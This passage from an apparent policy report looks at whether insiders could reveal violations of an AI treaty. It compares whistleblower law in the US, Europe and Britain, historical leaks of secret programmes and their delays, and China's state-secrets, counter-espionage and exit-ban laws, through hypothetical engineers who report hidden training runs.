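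The sample includes only successful cases, nearly three-quarters of them American, and over-represents famous people. Fame almost certainly explains part of the low figure for anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list. It may also inflate the figures for retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better story. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate an ordinary whistleblower's risk of retaliation, but it does show that even successful whistleblowers in a country with a free press and independent courts often suffered badly for reporting.

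Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report outside it. Many apparently gave up on their employers. A treaty body that relied on companies to pass reports on would hear from some of these people late or not at all.

### 25,000 tips and 47 awards

According to Beri and Baker, the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Scher uses as a model for rewards, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 fiscal year, the commission received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

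That is about one award for every 530 tips, but the ratio does not measure how many tips were useful. Cases take years, so most of the awards came from earlier tips, and the commission pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the programme has 30 to 50 employees, so each would have 500 to 830 tips to sort through per year.

An AI treaty body would probably hear from far fewer people, but its staff would need to understand chips and training runs. A hidden project might also finish while a good report waited in the queue. Beri and Baker recommend a well-funded office that accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.

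### Telling a foreign government or a treaty body

All the outside recipients named in SB 53, New York's labour law and S.1792 are American. California's attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, after considering any risk to trade secrets or national security. The California Legislature provided no route for sending reports to another country or an international organisation.

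An American engineer who took the same evidence abroad could be committing a crime even if none of it was classified. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who passes on stolen trade secrets knowing that this will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. S.1792 reflects the same priorities, since it encourages staff to report security lapses that could let outsiders, including foreign entities, acquire AI technology. Congress would therefore have to change several laws, including some unrelated to whistleblowing, before the draft treaty could let an American take evidence to Beijing.

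Europe comes closer to what Rotblat wanted. A worker in Paris can report a French AI company to the AI Office in Brussels, which stands above the national governments, and an EU directive requires France to protect that worker. But reporting is a right rather than a duty, the reports concern companies, and the member states excluded their own national security from the arrangement.

An engineer in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, because American companies that sell their models in Europe must follow the AI Act. The office might act on the report, but SB 53 would not protect the engineer for making it, and a European directive would be hard to enforce against an employer in California. British law could in principle protect a worker who reported to a foreign body, but only if the report met strict conditions and a tribunal thought it reasonable.

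### Classified work

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the Pentagon commissioned a secret training run that broke an AI treaty, the run might still count as lawful, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States internationally but are not enforceable in domestic law until Congress acts.

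European protections have much the same limits. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive does not affect national rules on classified information. In Britain, the 1998 act does not protect a disclosure that is itself an offence, for instance under the Official Secrets Acts. Among campaigners, Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to protect some disclosures to the public, but not those involving classified information.

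A government could therefore remove most of these protections from AI researchers by classifying their work. In the United States, intelligence staff and contractors could still take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress. A separate law protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals, but it has had a gap when a federal employee orders the reprisal, which matters for violations directed by the state. In April 2026, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to take up a bill to close that gap (Congressional Record, 2026).

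An engineer with a security clearance who learned that the US government was breaking an AI treaty could lawfully use these channels to tell an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, a member of an intelligence committee. Neither would be required to tell the other parties to the treaty, and the engineer would risk prosecution for telling them directly.

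## Leaks of secret national-security programmes in democracies

Insiders and journalists in democracies have exposed large secret programmes, but often only after several years. Some secrets lasted for decades even though thousands of people knew them. Sceptics of societal verification nevertheless assume that a democracy could not hide a treaty violation for long.

### Five leaks

| Secret | Began | Rough number who knew | Became public | What happened to the source |
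|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam | 1967 | 36 authors, plus the readers of about 15 copies | June 1971, in the New York Times (4 years) | Daniel Ellsberg stood trial, but the case collapsed |
| Israel's nuclear weapons | Late 1950s | About 2,700 staff at the Dimona site, of whom about 150 had access to the weapons plant | October 1986, in the Sunday Times (about 28 years) | Israeli agents kidnapped Mordechai Vanunu, who spent 18 years in prison |
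| Warrantless wiretapping in the United States | October 2001 | Over 500 by June 2002; about 3,000 by January 2007 | December 2005, in the New York Times (just over 4 years) | The FBI raided Thomas Tamm's home; prosecutors never charged him |
| The CIA's secret prisons | Spring 2002 | Unknown; CIA staff and a few officials in each host country | November 2005, in the Washington Post (about 3½ years) | The CIA dismissed an officer over contacts with reporters; she denied being the source |
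| Bulk collection of American phone records | October 2001 | Probably thousands | June 2013, in the Guardian (nearly 12 years) | Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden, who lives in Russia |

The table cannot show how often democracies keep such programmes secret, because it includes only those that were exposed. It also makes exposure look more sudden than it was. American newspapers reported a suspicious reactor at Dimona in December 1960. The Washington Post described secret CIA interrogations abroad in December 2002, and USA Today reported the collection of phone records in 2006. Later leaks added proof and detail. Vanunu's photographs and testimony led experts to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. Under a treaty with strong inspection rights, an early, vague report might be enough to justify a visit.

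### Four years of wiretapping

The wiretapping case is unusually well documented, partly because Snowden later leaked a draft report by the Inspector General of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court warrant. The agency cleared more than 190 people for the programme within 30 days and more than 500 by June 2002. Some learned only that the programme existed, while others could see whom it was targeting.

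The first known tip to the press came from Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer. He had asked a Senate staffer whether Congress knew about the programme, but she would not say. According to Frontline, she warned him that whistleblowers "frequently don't end up very well". He then telephoned the New York Times anonymously. KUNC's *Justice Drops Probe Of Leaker Who Exposed Bush-Era Wiretapping* (2011) reports that Tamm later said he thought the public and the other branches of government ought to know. The NSA's director had already been briefing senior members of the congressional intelligence committees since October 2001, but they also had to keep the programme secret.

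The Times published the story on 16 December 2005, using nearly a dozen sources. Tamm's tip came 18 months earlier, according to the Ridenhour Prizes' *Truth-Telling Prize Recipient, 2009*. The newspaper at first agreed to the government's request to keep the programme secret. Its editors agonised for more than a year, and Bush summoned the editor and publisher to the Oval Office for a final appeal, according to a paper from the Shorenstein Center (2012). No competing newspaper found the story in the meantime.

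The programme ran for about 32 months before Tamm called the Times and about 50 months before the public learned of it. A treaty body with its own reporting channel could have shortened that 18-month gap by asking questions as soon as it received the same tip. But it could have done nothing about the first 32 months, when hundreds of people knew of the programme and nobody is known to have gone to the press.

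Tamm suffered serious consequences even without a trial. ABA Journal reports that investigators raided his house and questioned his wife and two of his children, and that he was more than $30,000 in debt after leaving the Justice Department. He learned only around 2010 that the investigation was over.

### Secrets that lasted

| Secret | Began | Rough number involved | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
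| The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | 1942 | Nearly 129,000 at its peak, most of whom did not know its purpose | August 1945, when the US government announced it (3 years) |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park in Britain | 1939 | About 10,000 staff at its peak | 1974, in a former intelligence officer's book (35 years) |
| Secret CIA and West German ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines | 1970 | A small number of intelligence officers and company managers | February 2020, when journalists obtained a CIA history (about 50 years) |

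All three projects relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. Thousands of Manhattan Project workers operated uranium enrichment equipment without knowing what it was for. The scientists at Los Alamos knew more, so the government isolated them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how families lived behind fences, had their communications closely monitored, and had to report contact with outsiders. In 1943 the Office of Censorship also asked editors not to mention atomic research, and most complied.

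An employee of a secret operation may have little to reveal, as the case of Crypto AG shows. The CIA and its West German partner rigged the company's machines to read the messages of governments that bought them. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he could not confess because he did not know about the rigging. After his release he discussed his suspicions with journalists, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published evidence of the company's links with the NSA. The company continued to sell machines for more than 20 years afterwards.

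Belief in the cause also kept people quiet. Staff at Los Alamos and Bletchley were helping to fight Nazi Germany, and many of the scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Rotblat, who later championed citizens' reporting, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned the attempt. He objected to continuing the work but did not expose it, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. At the time, no treaty prohibited the project and no international authority existed to receive a report.

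A rival state can learn of a secret programme that the press has not reported. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos who sympathised with communism, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages to Moscow. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Rotblat later wanted scientists to watch for similar halts in publication.

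These cases slightly strengthen the sceptics' argument that a closed state can learn an open state's secrets, because a treaty partner needs to find out about a violation even if the public does not. But a government that learns of a violation from spies may be unable to prove it without endangering them. The spies at Los Alamos also helped another country build the weapon, which is what treaty negotiators would most want to prevent.

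### The Espionage Act

Fear of prosecution is another reason to stay silent. In the United States the main threat is the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers disclosures to newspapers as well as to foreign governments. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, found that no defendant had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. Ellsberg avoided conviction because the government had broken the law. Its misconduct included undisclosed wiretaps and a burglary at his psychiatrist's office.

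A leaker's good motives make little difference to legal guilt. In the 1980s, Samuel Morison, a naval analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet ship. He said he wanted to alert Americans to the Soviet threat, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had knowingly given secret photographs to someone not entitled to them.

For some offences under the act, prosecutors must show that an official who described a secret to an outsider had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. They need not show this if the official handed over a document or photograph. A treaty inspectorate would probably want documents, because it could check them, but an American who supplied them would be easier to convict.

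Sentences have varied widely. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator, received 20 months in prison for leaking to a blogger, and Stephen Kim, a State Department analyst, received 13 months for telling a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear plans. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables, received a 35-year sentence, which President Obama later commuted. Prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official, with ten felonies over disclosures about mismanagement. The case collapsed when it emerged that much of the material was unclassified or already public, and he pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour. The judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

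Reporting a concern through an official channel does not protect someone who later leaks it. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, told the Senate Intelligence Committee he was concerned about an operation to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran. A jury later convicted him of disclosing the operation to a reporter, and he received 42 months in prison.

### Ten complaints in ten years

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine 2024) describes the channel Congress created in 1998 for intelligence staff to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to report a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and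 follow instructions on protecting secrets. If the violation was state-directed, the agency head may have ordered it.

The 1998 act set out this procedure but did not protect people who used it from reprisals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently*, inspectors general counted only ten complaints under the act between January 1999 and 2009. They judged three to be urgent and credible and sent them to Congress. The wiretapping and the secret prisons began during that decade. Staff could also complain through other channels, so more than ten people may have spoken up, but they seldom used the route Congress had designed for the most serious cases.

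Congress and the White House have since strengthened the system:

- In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies and banned reprisals against people who complained to that office.
- A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 extended protection, and the law covered staff who went to members of the intelligence committees.
- In 2018 Congress protected contractors from reprisals. Snowden, who was a contractor, had said that nobody in his position had a protected way to complain.
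- In 2022 it gave inspectors general the sole power to decide whether a complaint is urgent.

Congress made the last change after an August 2019 complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but Justice Department lawyers disagreed, and the acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. It reached Congress on 25 September, two months after the phone call it described, and led to Trump's impeachment. The official channel was far faster than any of the leaks in the first table, though it exposed a single conversation rather than a hidden programme.

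The protections still have large gaps. An employee who loses a security clearance in retaliation cannot sue over it, and the protections do not cover people who disclose classified information to journalists or foreign governments.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The US government has recently prosecuted several people who disclosed classified information for very different reasons. In January 2025, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty to leaking documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran (The Intercept, 2025). He was later sentenced to 37 months in prison. *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026) describes the case of Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for disloyal insiders. In December 2026, John Bolton, a former national security adviser, was sentenced to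 six months in prison for sending classified information to relatives, according to *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (Associated Press, 2026).

Other cases concern alleged disclosures to journalists. The Associated Press' *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case* (2026) reports that Aurelio Perez-Lugones was indicted in January, accused of sharing secrets with a reporter. The FBI had searched the home of Hannah Natanson of the Washington Post the week before. In April prosecutors charged army veteran Courtney Williams with leaking classified material to a journalist.

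In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) explains how investigators say they identified him. Five online articles appeared to match classified reports, so investigators compared database records of who had opened the reports with records of who had read the articles from the government site. At most six people there had visited the journalist's page, and investigators found only one who had opened all five reports and all five articles.

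Whether or not Brinksman is guilty, the same method would work on a treaty informant, because computer records can narrow an already short list of suspects. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA also began requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks, and it monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Leaks that were possible in 1971 or 2013 may therefore be harder now, even in a country with a free press.

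### Would a warning come in time?

Rahman's case shows that leaks can happen very quickly. The Israeli documents appeared on social media within days of their preparation, and prosecutors said the leak led Israel to delay its attack. But many analysts could read those documents. A government hiding a treaty violation would restrict the evidence to far fewer people, as the Bush administration did with the wiretapping.

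Suppose a government took two years to build a hidden data centre and six months to train a forbidden AI model there. An insider who waited as long as Tamm did would speak two months after the training ended, and the public would learn of the project nearly two years after it ended. The CIA's prison in Poland was also exposed only after it had closed. It operated from December 2002 to September 2003, and the Washington Post revealed the prison network more than two years later. Even then, the newspaper withheld the names of the Eastern European countries at the request of American officials.

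Late exposure would be more useful under a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons than under one limiting AI training. A hidden arsenal threatens other countries for as long as it exists, so a report made in the arsenal's tenth year could still lead inspectors to it.

These delays also affect the argument about one-sided transparency. Over ten years, an American violation seems much more likely to reach the newspapers than a Chinese one. Over the first two years the difference may be small, because an American government could probably also keep a small, well-guarded project secret. An open state that signed an AI treaty would therefore be less exposed in the short run than sceptics assume, and its rivals would have less reason to rely on its press to reveal a violation.

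### When the secret breaks a treaty

Most of the staff in these cases could believe their work was lawful. People who knew their government was violating a treaty might speak sooner, and one British case suggests that they can. On 31 January 2003, an NSA official asked Britain for help spying on United Nations delegations before a vote on invading Iraq. Within weeks, Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked the message because she hoped to prevent a war she considered illegal. The Observer published it on 2 March, but the invasion went ahead. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the war.

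The secret prisons are a less encouraging case, because treaty membership did not lead to a prompt public report. The United States had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Poland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by hosting a prison. Justice Department lawyers had told the CIA that its interrogation methods were legal, so staff who had doubts also had official reassurance.

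A government can provide such reassurance without letting anyone examine it. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the legal opinion supporting the wiretapping, the vice president's lawyer refused, but read him a few paragraphs over the telephone. The NSA's own inspector general thought it "strange" that the agency was told to run a legally doubtful programme without seeing the reasoning. Some private companies were more cautious. One declined to take part because it feared legal liability, and the NSA stopped seeking another's help when that company's lawyer wanted outside advice, but neither company exposed the programme.

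Senior officials who think a programme is unlawful may also prefer to oppose it inside the government. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to approve the wiretapping, and he and several colleagues prepared to resign. Bush agreed to change the programme, and the public heard nothing about the dispute for more than a year. Under a treaty, a similar protest might end a violation without the other parties ever learning that the violation had occurred.

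Whistleblowers may not report small violations. In 2000, a group of scientists in South Korea, a democracy and a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, which the country should have declared to the IAEA. No whistleblower came forward over the next four years. The work came to light in 2004, when the government declared it after accepting the IAEA's stronger reporting rules. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

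A treaty is therefore likely to speed up reporting only if staff can recognise a violation for themselves. That would be hard if the treaty banned "dangerous" AI research, since a government lawyer could always assure them that their work was safe. A limit on the number of chips in an undeclared building would be harder to explain away, because an engineer could count them.

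## Chinese secrecy and counter-espionage law as it bears on AI insiders

A Chinese engineer who told a treaty body about a hidden data centre could go to prison for life, even if nobody had marked the information secret. Democracies also imprison people for disclosing secrets abroad, but Chinese law covers more kinds of information, officials can decide after the disclosure that it was secret, and the engineer would find it harder to leave the country first. The Chinese government also pays insiders to report companies to its own regulators, so the engineer's risk depends heavily on who receives the report.

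### What counts as a secret

China's legislature passed the State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, notes that the latest version keeps the original broad definition of state secrets. Article 2 defines them as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, LexisNexis translation, 2024). Article 13 lists the fields they can come from, including defence, foreign affairs, economic development, and science and technology. A large AI training run could therefore be a state secret even if it had no military purpose.

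Chinese law classifies state secrets as what the translation calls top secret if a leak would do extremely serious harm, secret if it would do serious harm, and confidential if it would do harm.

NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) gives the Chinese text of the provisions on who decides what is a state secret. The head of a government body or other authorised unit, or someone the head appoints, approves each classification. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels of classification, and city-level bodies can use the lower two. A unit that lacks the authority to classify something must start protecting it before asking a higher body to decide. The secrecy administration releases its detailed lists of secret matters only to the people concerned, so an engineer may be unable to check whether the number of chips in a building is on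 one.

When investigators handle a suspected leak, the national or a provincial secrecy administration rules on whether the information was secret and at what level. This second decision matters more to a defendant, who has no legal way to challenge it. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer buy a database of Chinese oil wells. His supporters said officials had classified the database only after the sale.

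The law has some checks on officials who classify too much. The secrecy administration must have improper classifications corrected, and the officials who made them face discipline if the consequences were serious. But unlike an American presidential order, the law has no article forbidding officials to classify information to hide illegal conduct.

Article 36 also covers data that become secret only when combined. An engineer who estimated the size of a hidden cluster from non-secret invoices, power readings and staff rotas might therefore possess a state secret.

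The 2024 revision added a weaker category, "work secrets". Article 64 defines these as matters that a government body or similar unit produces or obtains in its work, which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* plays down the danger to companies and reads the article as mainly concerning government staff. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* similarly finds that the revision mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. An engineer who builds consumer chatbots may therefore rarely encounter this law at work, but could still face criminal liability for sending information abroad, because the Criminal Law protects more than state secrets.

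### Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad

Article 111 of the Criminal Law is the most dangerous provision for the engineer. It applies to anyone who "steals, spies on, or illegally purchases or provides state secrets or intelligence" for an organisation, institution or individual overseas, according to the English text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

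The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" in guidance that took effect in January 2001. In the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's translation, *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, the term covers items that involve the nation's security and interests but are not public, or should not be made public under the relevant regulations. An unannounced data centre would easily fit this definition. The lack of a secrecy marking is no defence for people who knew, or should have known, that an item related to national security.

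The court's guidance ties the sentence to the level and number of secrets:

| What the person supplied | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Any top secret item, three or more items at the secret level, or anything that did especially serious harm | 10 years to life |
| One item at the secret level, three or more at the confidential level, or anything that did serious harm | 5 to 10 years |
| A confidential item, or intelligence that is not a state secret | Up to 5 years, or a lighter penalty such as short-term custody |

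Courts can also confiscate property. Under Article 113, they can impose the death penalty if the crime did extremely serious harm to the state and the people.

An engineer might report a data centre's location, the number of chips in it and what they were training. If the secrecy administration classified each fact at the secret level, revealing one would carry 5 to 10 years in prison, but revealing all three could carry 10 years to life. A treaty body needs details like these to find and check the site, so a more useful report could bring a longer sentence.

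Neither Article 111 nor the court's guidance makes an exception for people who act in the public interest. In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years for emailing his notes on official instructions about news coverage to a website based in New York, though he had not been working for a spy agency. However, because Article 111 includes the word "illegally", it would not cover reports to a treaty body if a law authorised them.

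Follow-up questions from a treaty inspector could put the engineer in more danger. An inspector who received a promising report would naturally ask for more evidence, such as a copy of the electricity contract. Article 110 punishes anyone who joins an espionage organisation or accepts a mission from one, normally with 10 years to life in prison. If the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, regarded the treaty body as a front for foreign spies, prosecutors could call the inspector's request a mission.

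The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in April 2023, reinforces these provisions. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the revision extended the protection of state secrets to other information related to national security and interests. Under Article 4, espionage includes providing such information in collusion with an overseas institution, even one that is not a spy agency (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). A treaty body with headquarters in Vienna would probably count as such an institution. Opening an office in Beijing might not solve the problem, because the State Secrets Law controls the supply of secrets to foreign organisations' offices in China in the same way as sending them abroad.

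### Colleagues and hotlines

State security officers have broad powers to identify whoever made a report. With approval from a city-level chief, they can examine phones and computers, search people and premises, and freeze property. They can question someone for up to 24 hours in complex cases, and can delay telling the family if doing so immediately might hinder the investigation. Colleagues may not refuse to answer questions and must answer truthfully.

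Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law also requires colleagues, like any other citizen or organisation, to report espionage promptly to state security if they discover it. Other government bodies that receive such reports must pass them on immediately. The Ministry of State Security runs a national hotline, 12339, and a website for reports, and must keep informants' identities confidential. Under rules it issued in 2022, it can pay more than 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, for an especially valuable report.

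China already has much of the system Rotblat wanted, including a legal duty to report, a public channel and protection for informants, but its purpose is to catch people who give information to foreigners. If China joined a treaty with a Rotblat clause without changing its secrecy and counter-espionage law, the treaty would require an engineer to report a hidden data centre to the treaty body, while Chinese law would require colleagues to report the engineer for doing so.

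The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) could undermine interviews as well. It requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies demand their help. People who obstruct that work face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out that the agencies' role includes supporting Party rule.

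The equal-length visits that Baker and colleagues propose would not protect employees from questioning afterwards. Chinese intelligence officers could ask every employee what the verifier asked and how they answered. An employee who had revealed a violation would then have to confess or lie. A treaty would have to prohibit such questioning, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

### Published sentences

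Chinese authorities publicise some of the harshest sentences. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death for selling about 150,000 documents to a foreign spy agency. Huang had worked at a research institute that handled secret codes. His wife and brother-in-law went to prison. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a former research institute engineer, identified only by the surname Liu, had been sentenced to death for selling secrets abroad.

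According to the authorities, both men sold secrets to foreign intelligence agencies, so their cases do not show how a court would treat an engineer who reported a treaty violation without being paid for it. The ministry also chooses which cases to publicise, probably partly to deter others, so the publicised cases are a poor guide to the usual sentence. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, celebrates the revised law's first year and highlights a case involving the British intelligence service MI6. Such publicity may deter potential informants even if the usual sentence is not severe.

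### Leaving the country

An engineer who wanted to report from abroad would first have to leave China, and the State Secrets Law restricts travel by people whose posts give them access to secrets. The law divides them into core, important and general staff. They need approval to travel abroad, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or do major harm to national interests. After leaving such a post, people go through a cooling-off period, usually six months to three years, when the rules restrict their travel and choice of new job. They must still keep the secrets after that period ends.

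Most engineers at private AI companies probably do not hold such posts, but the government has other ways to stop them from leaving the country. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, the Ministry of State Security can temporarily bar any citizen from leaving if it thinks the person might harm national security once abroad, even if the person is not suspected of a crime.

In 2026 the government extended travel controls further into the AI industry:

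- Since the beginning of the year, it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises.
- On 15 September, new rules took effect that allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The grounds include breaking technology export rules and illegal activity overseas, as Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, reports.
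- Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed permission for even short trips abroad.

China had previously applied such restrictions to university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). The September rules also target Chinese engineers who work for foreign companies, according to a Kyodo report summarised in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. It is unclear how officials will enforce the rules. Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources, and the government has not published a list of the people covered.

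The sale of Manus, which makes an AI system that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, shows how far the Chinese government will go to keep AI technology and staff. Manus had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025 it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company, and that December the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in spring 2026 on national security grounds. The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026) reports that the authorities did not say which laws the deal had broken, and that they prevented Manus's two founders from leaving China. By then, employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore office.

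In August, Meta prepared to unwind the purchase completely, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), and Manus returned to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

The founders had sold a company, not exposed a violation, and the government appears to have been trying to protect technology. But travel bans also obstruct whistleblowers. A treaty that offers asylum does little for engineers who cannot leave the country, or who can leave only if their children stay behind. The controls may also encourage some specialists to emigrate early in their careers, before they know anything useful to a treaty body.

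### The reports that Beijing wants

The central government has good reason to encourage some insiders to report, because companies and local officials hide things from it too. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries by under-reporting air pollution and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that brings their city investment and prestige.

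In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on supervising businesses. The guidance called for systems to encourage whistleblowers and internal informants, and promised large rewards and strict protection to people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. In 2021 the market regulator and the finance ministry followed with a scheme that pays 1 to 5 per cent of the resulting fine, a smaller share than the American SEC pays. The scheme caps rewards at 1 million yuan per case and allows higher rates for a company's own staff.

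Chinese law also prohibits some retaliation. Under Article 254 of the Criminal Law, officials who abuse their power to retaliate against people who make complaints or accusations can go to prison for up to two years, or seven in serious cases. The National Intelligence Law gives citizens a right to report abuses by intelligence officers and forbids reprisals. These reports stay within the Chinese state, which decides whether to investigate and whether to tell anyone else. Officials may still punish people whose reports embarrass them, as the treatment of Chinese doctors who warned about disease outbreaks suggests.

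The Chinese government is willing to investigate leading AI companies. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and much of AI, was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. An engineer at either company could provide evidence that the regulator might struggle to obtain from outside.

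### Two engineers

Suppose China has signed an AI treaty and passed a domestic law limiting the size of training runs. An engineer in Hangzhou discovers that her employer, a private company, has used three times the permitted computing power and falsified its records. She sends the real logs to the Cyberspace Administration.

She has not supplied anything to an overseas organisation, so Article 111 does not apply. The regulator wants the information, and if the government extended its reward scheme to AI, she could receive 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for a report that led to a fine of 10 million yuan. Her main dangers are dismissal and a local government that wants to protect the company.

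She could still break the law by the way she reports. If the company also does secret work for the armed forces, some of the logs may be state secrets. The State Secrets Law forbids sending those by ordinary post or over an unprotected network, so even a complaint to the right authority could be an offence if she used a public web form. If the regulator ignored her and she published secret logs online, she could be prosecuted under Article 398, which covers leaks within China and carries up to seven years in prison.

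She may also be wrong about who ordered the violation. If a ministry had secretly approved the run, the regulator might drop the case, and the secrecy administration might rule that her logs were secret. The authorities would then know that she knew about a state-directed violation, while the other parties to the treaty would have learned nothing about it.

Another engineer works at a state laboratory in Sichuan, where the government is secretly training a model that the treaty forbids. He tells the treaty body where the site is and how many chips it contains.

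Almost every provision now works against him. The project concerns science and technology, and probably defence, so the laboratory will have classified it. He has given at least two secrets to an overseas institution, and if either is top secret, the sentence starts at 10 years. The treaty's prohibition does not help him, because nothing in the State Secrets Law prevents officials from classifying a treaty violation. Because he is on the staff and has access to secrets, he needs permission to travel, and state security can question everyone who worked with him.

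He could first report inside the government, perhaps to the officials who oversee the laboratory or to the Party's disciplinary inspectors. That would be safer if a rogue manager had ordered the work, but if the national leadership had ordered it, reporting would only identify him as a risk.

The first engineer's case is an exception to the claim that reporting works only in open societies. A treaty that depended on China to police its own companies could benefit from Chinese whistleblowers. But the engineer's report would help other countries only if Beijing chose to act on it or pass it on. A treaty could require each party to give the treaty body regular figures on the reports its regulators receive and how the regulators respond, though a government could leave out embarrassing reports.

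### What a treaty clause would have to change

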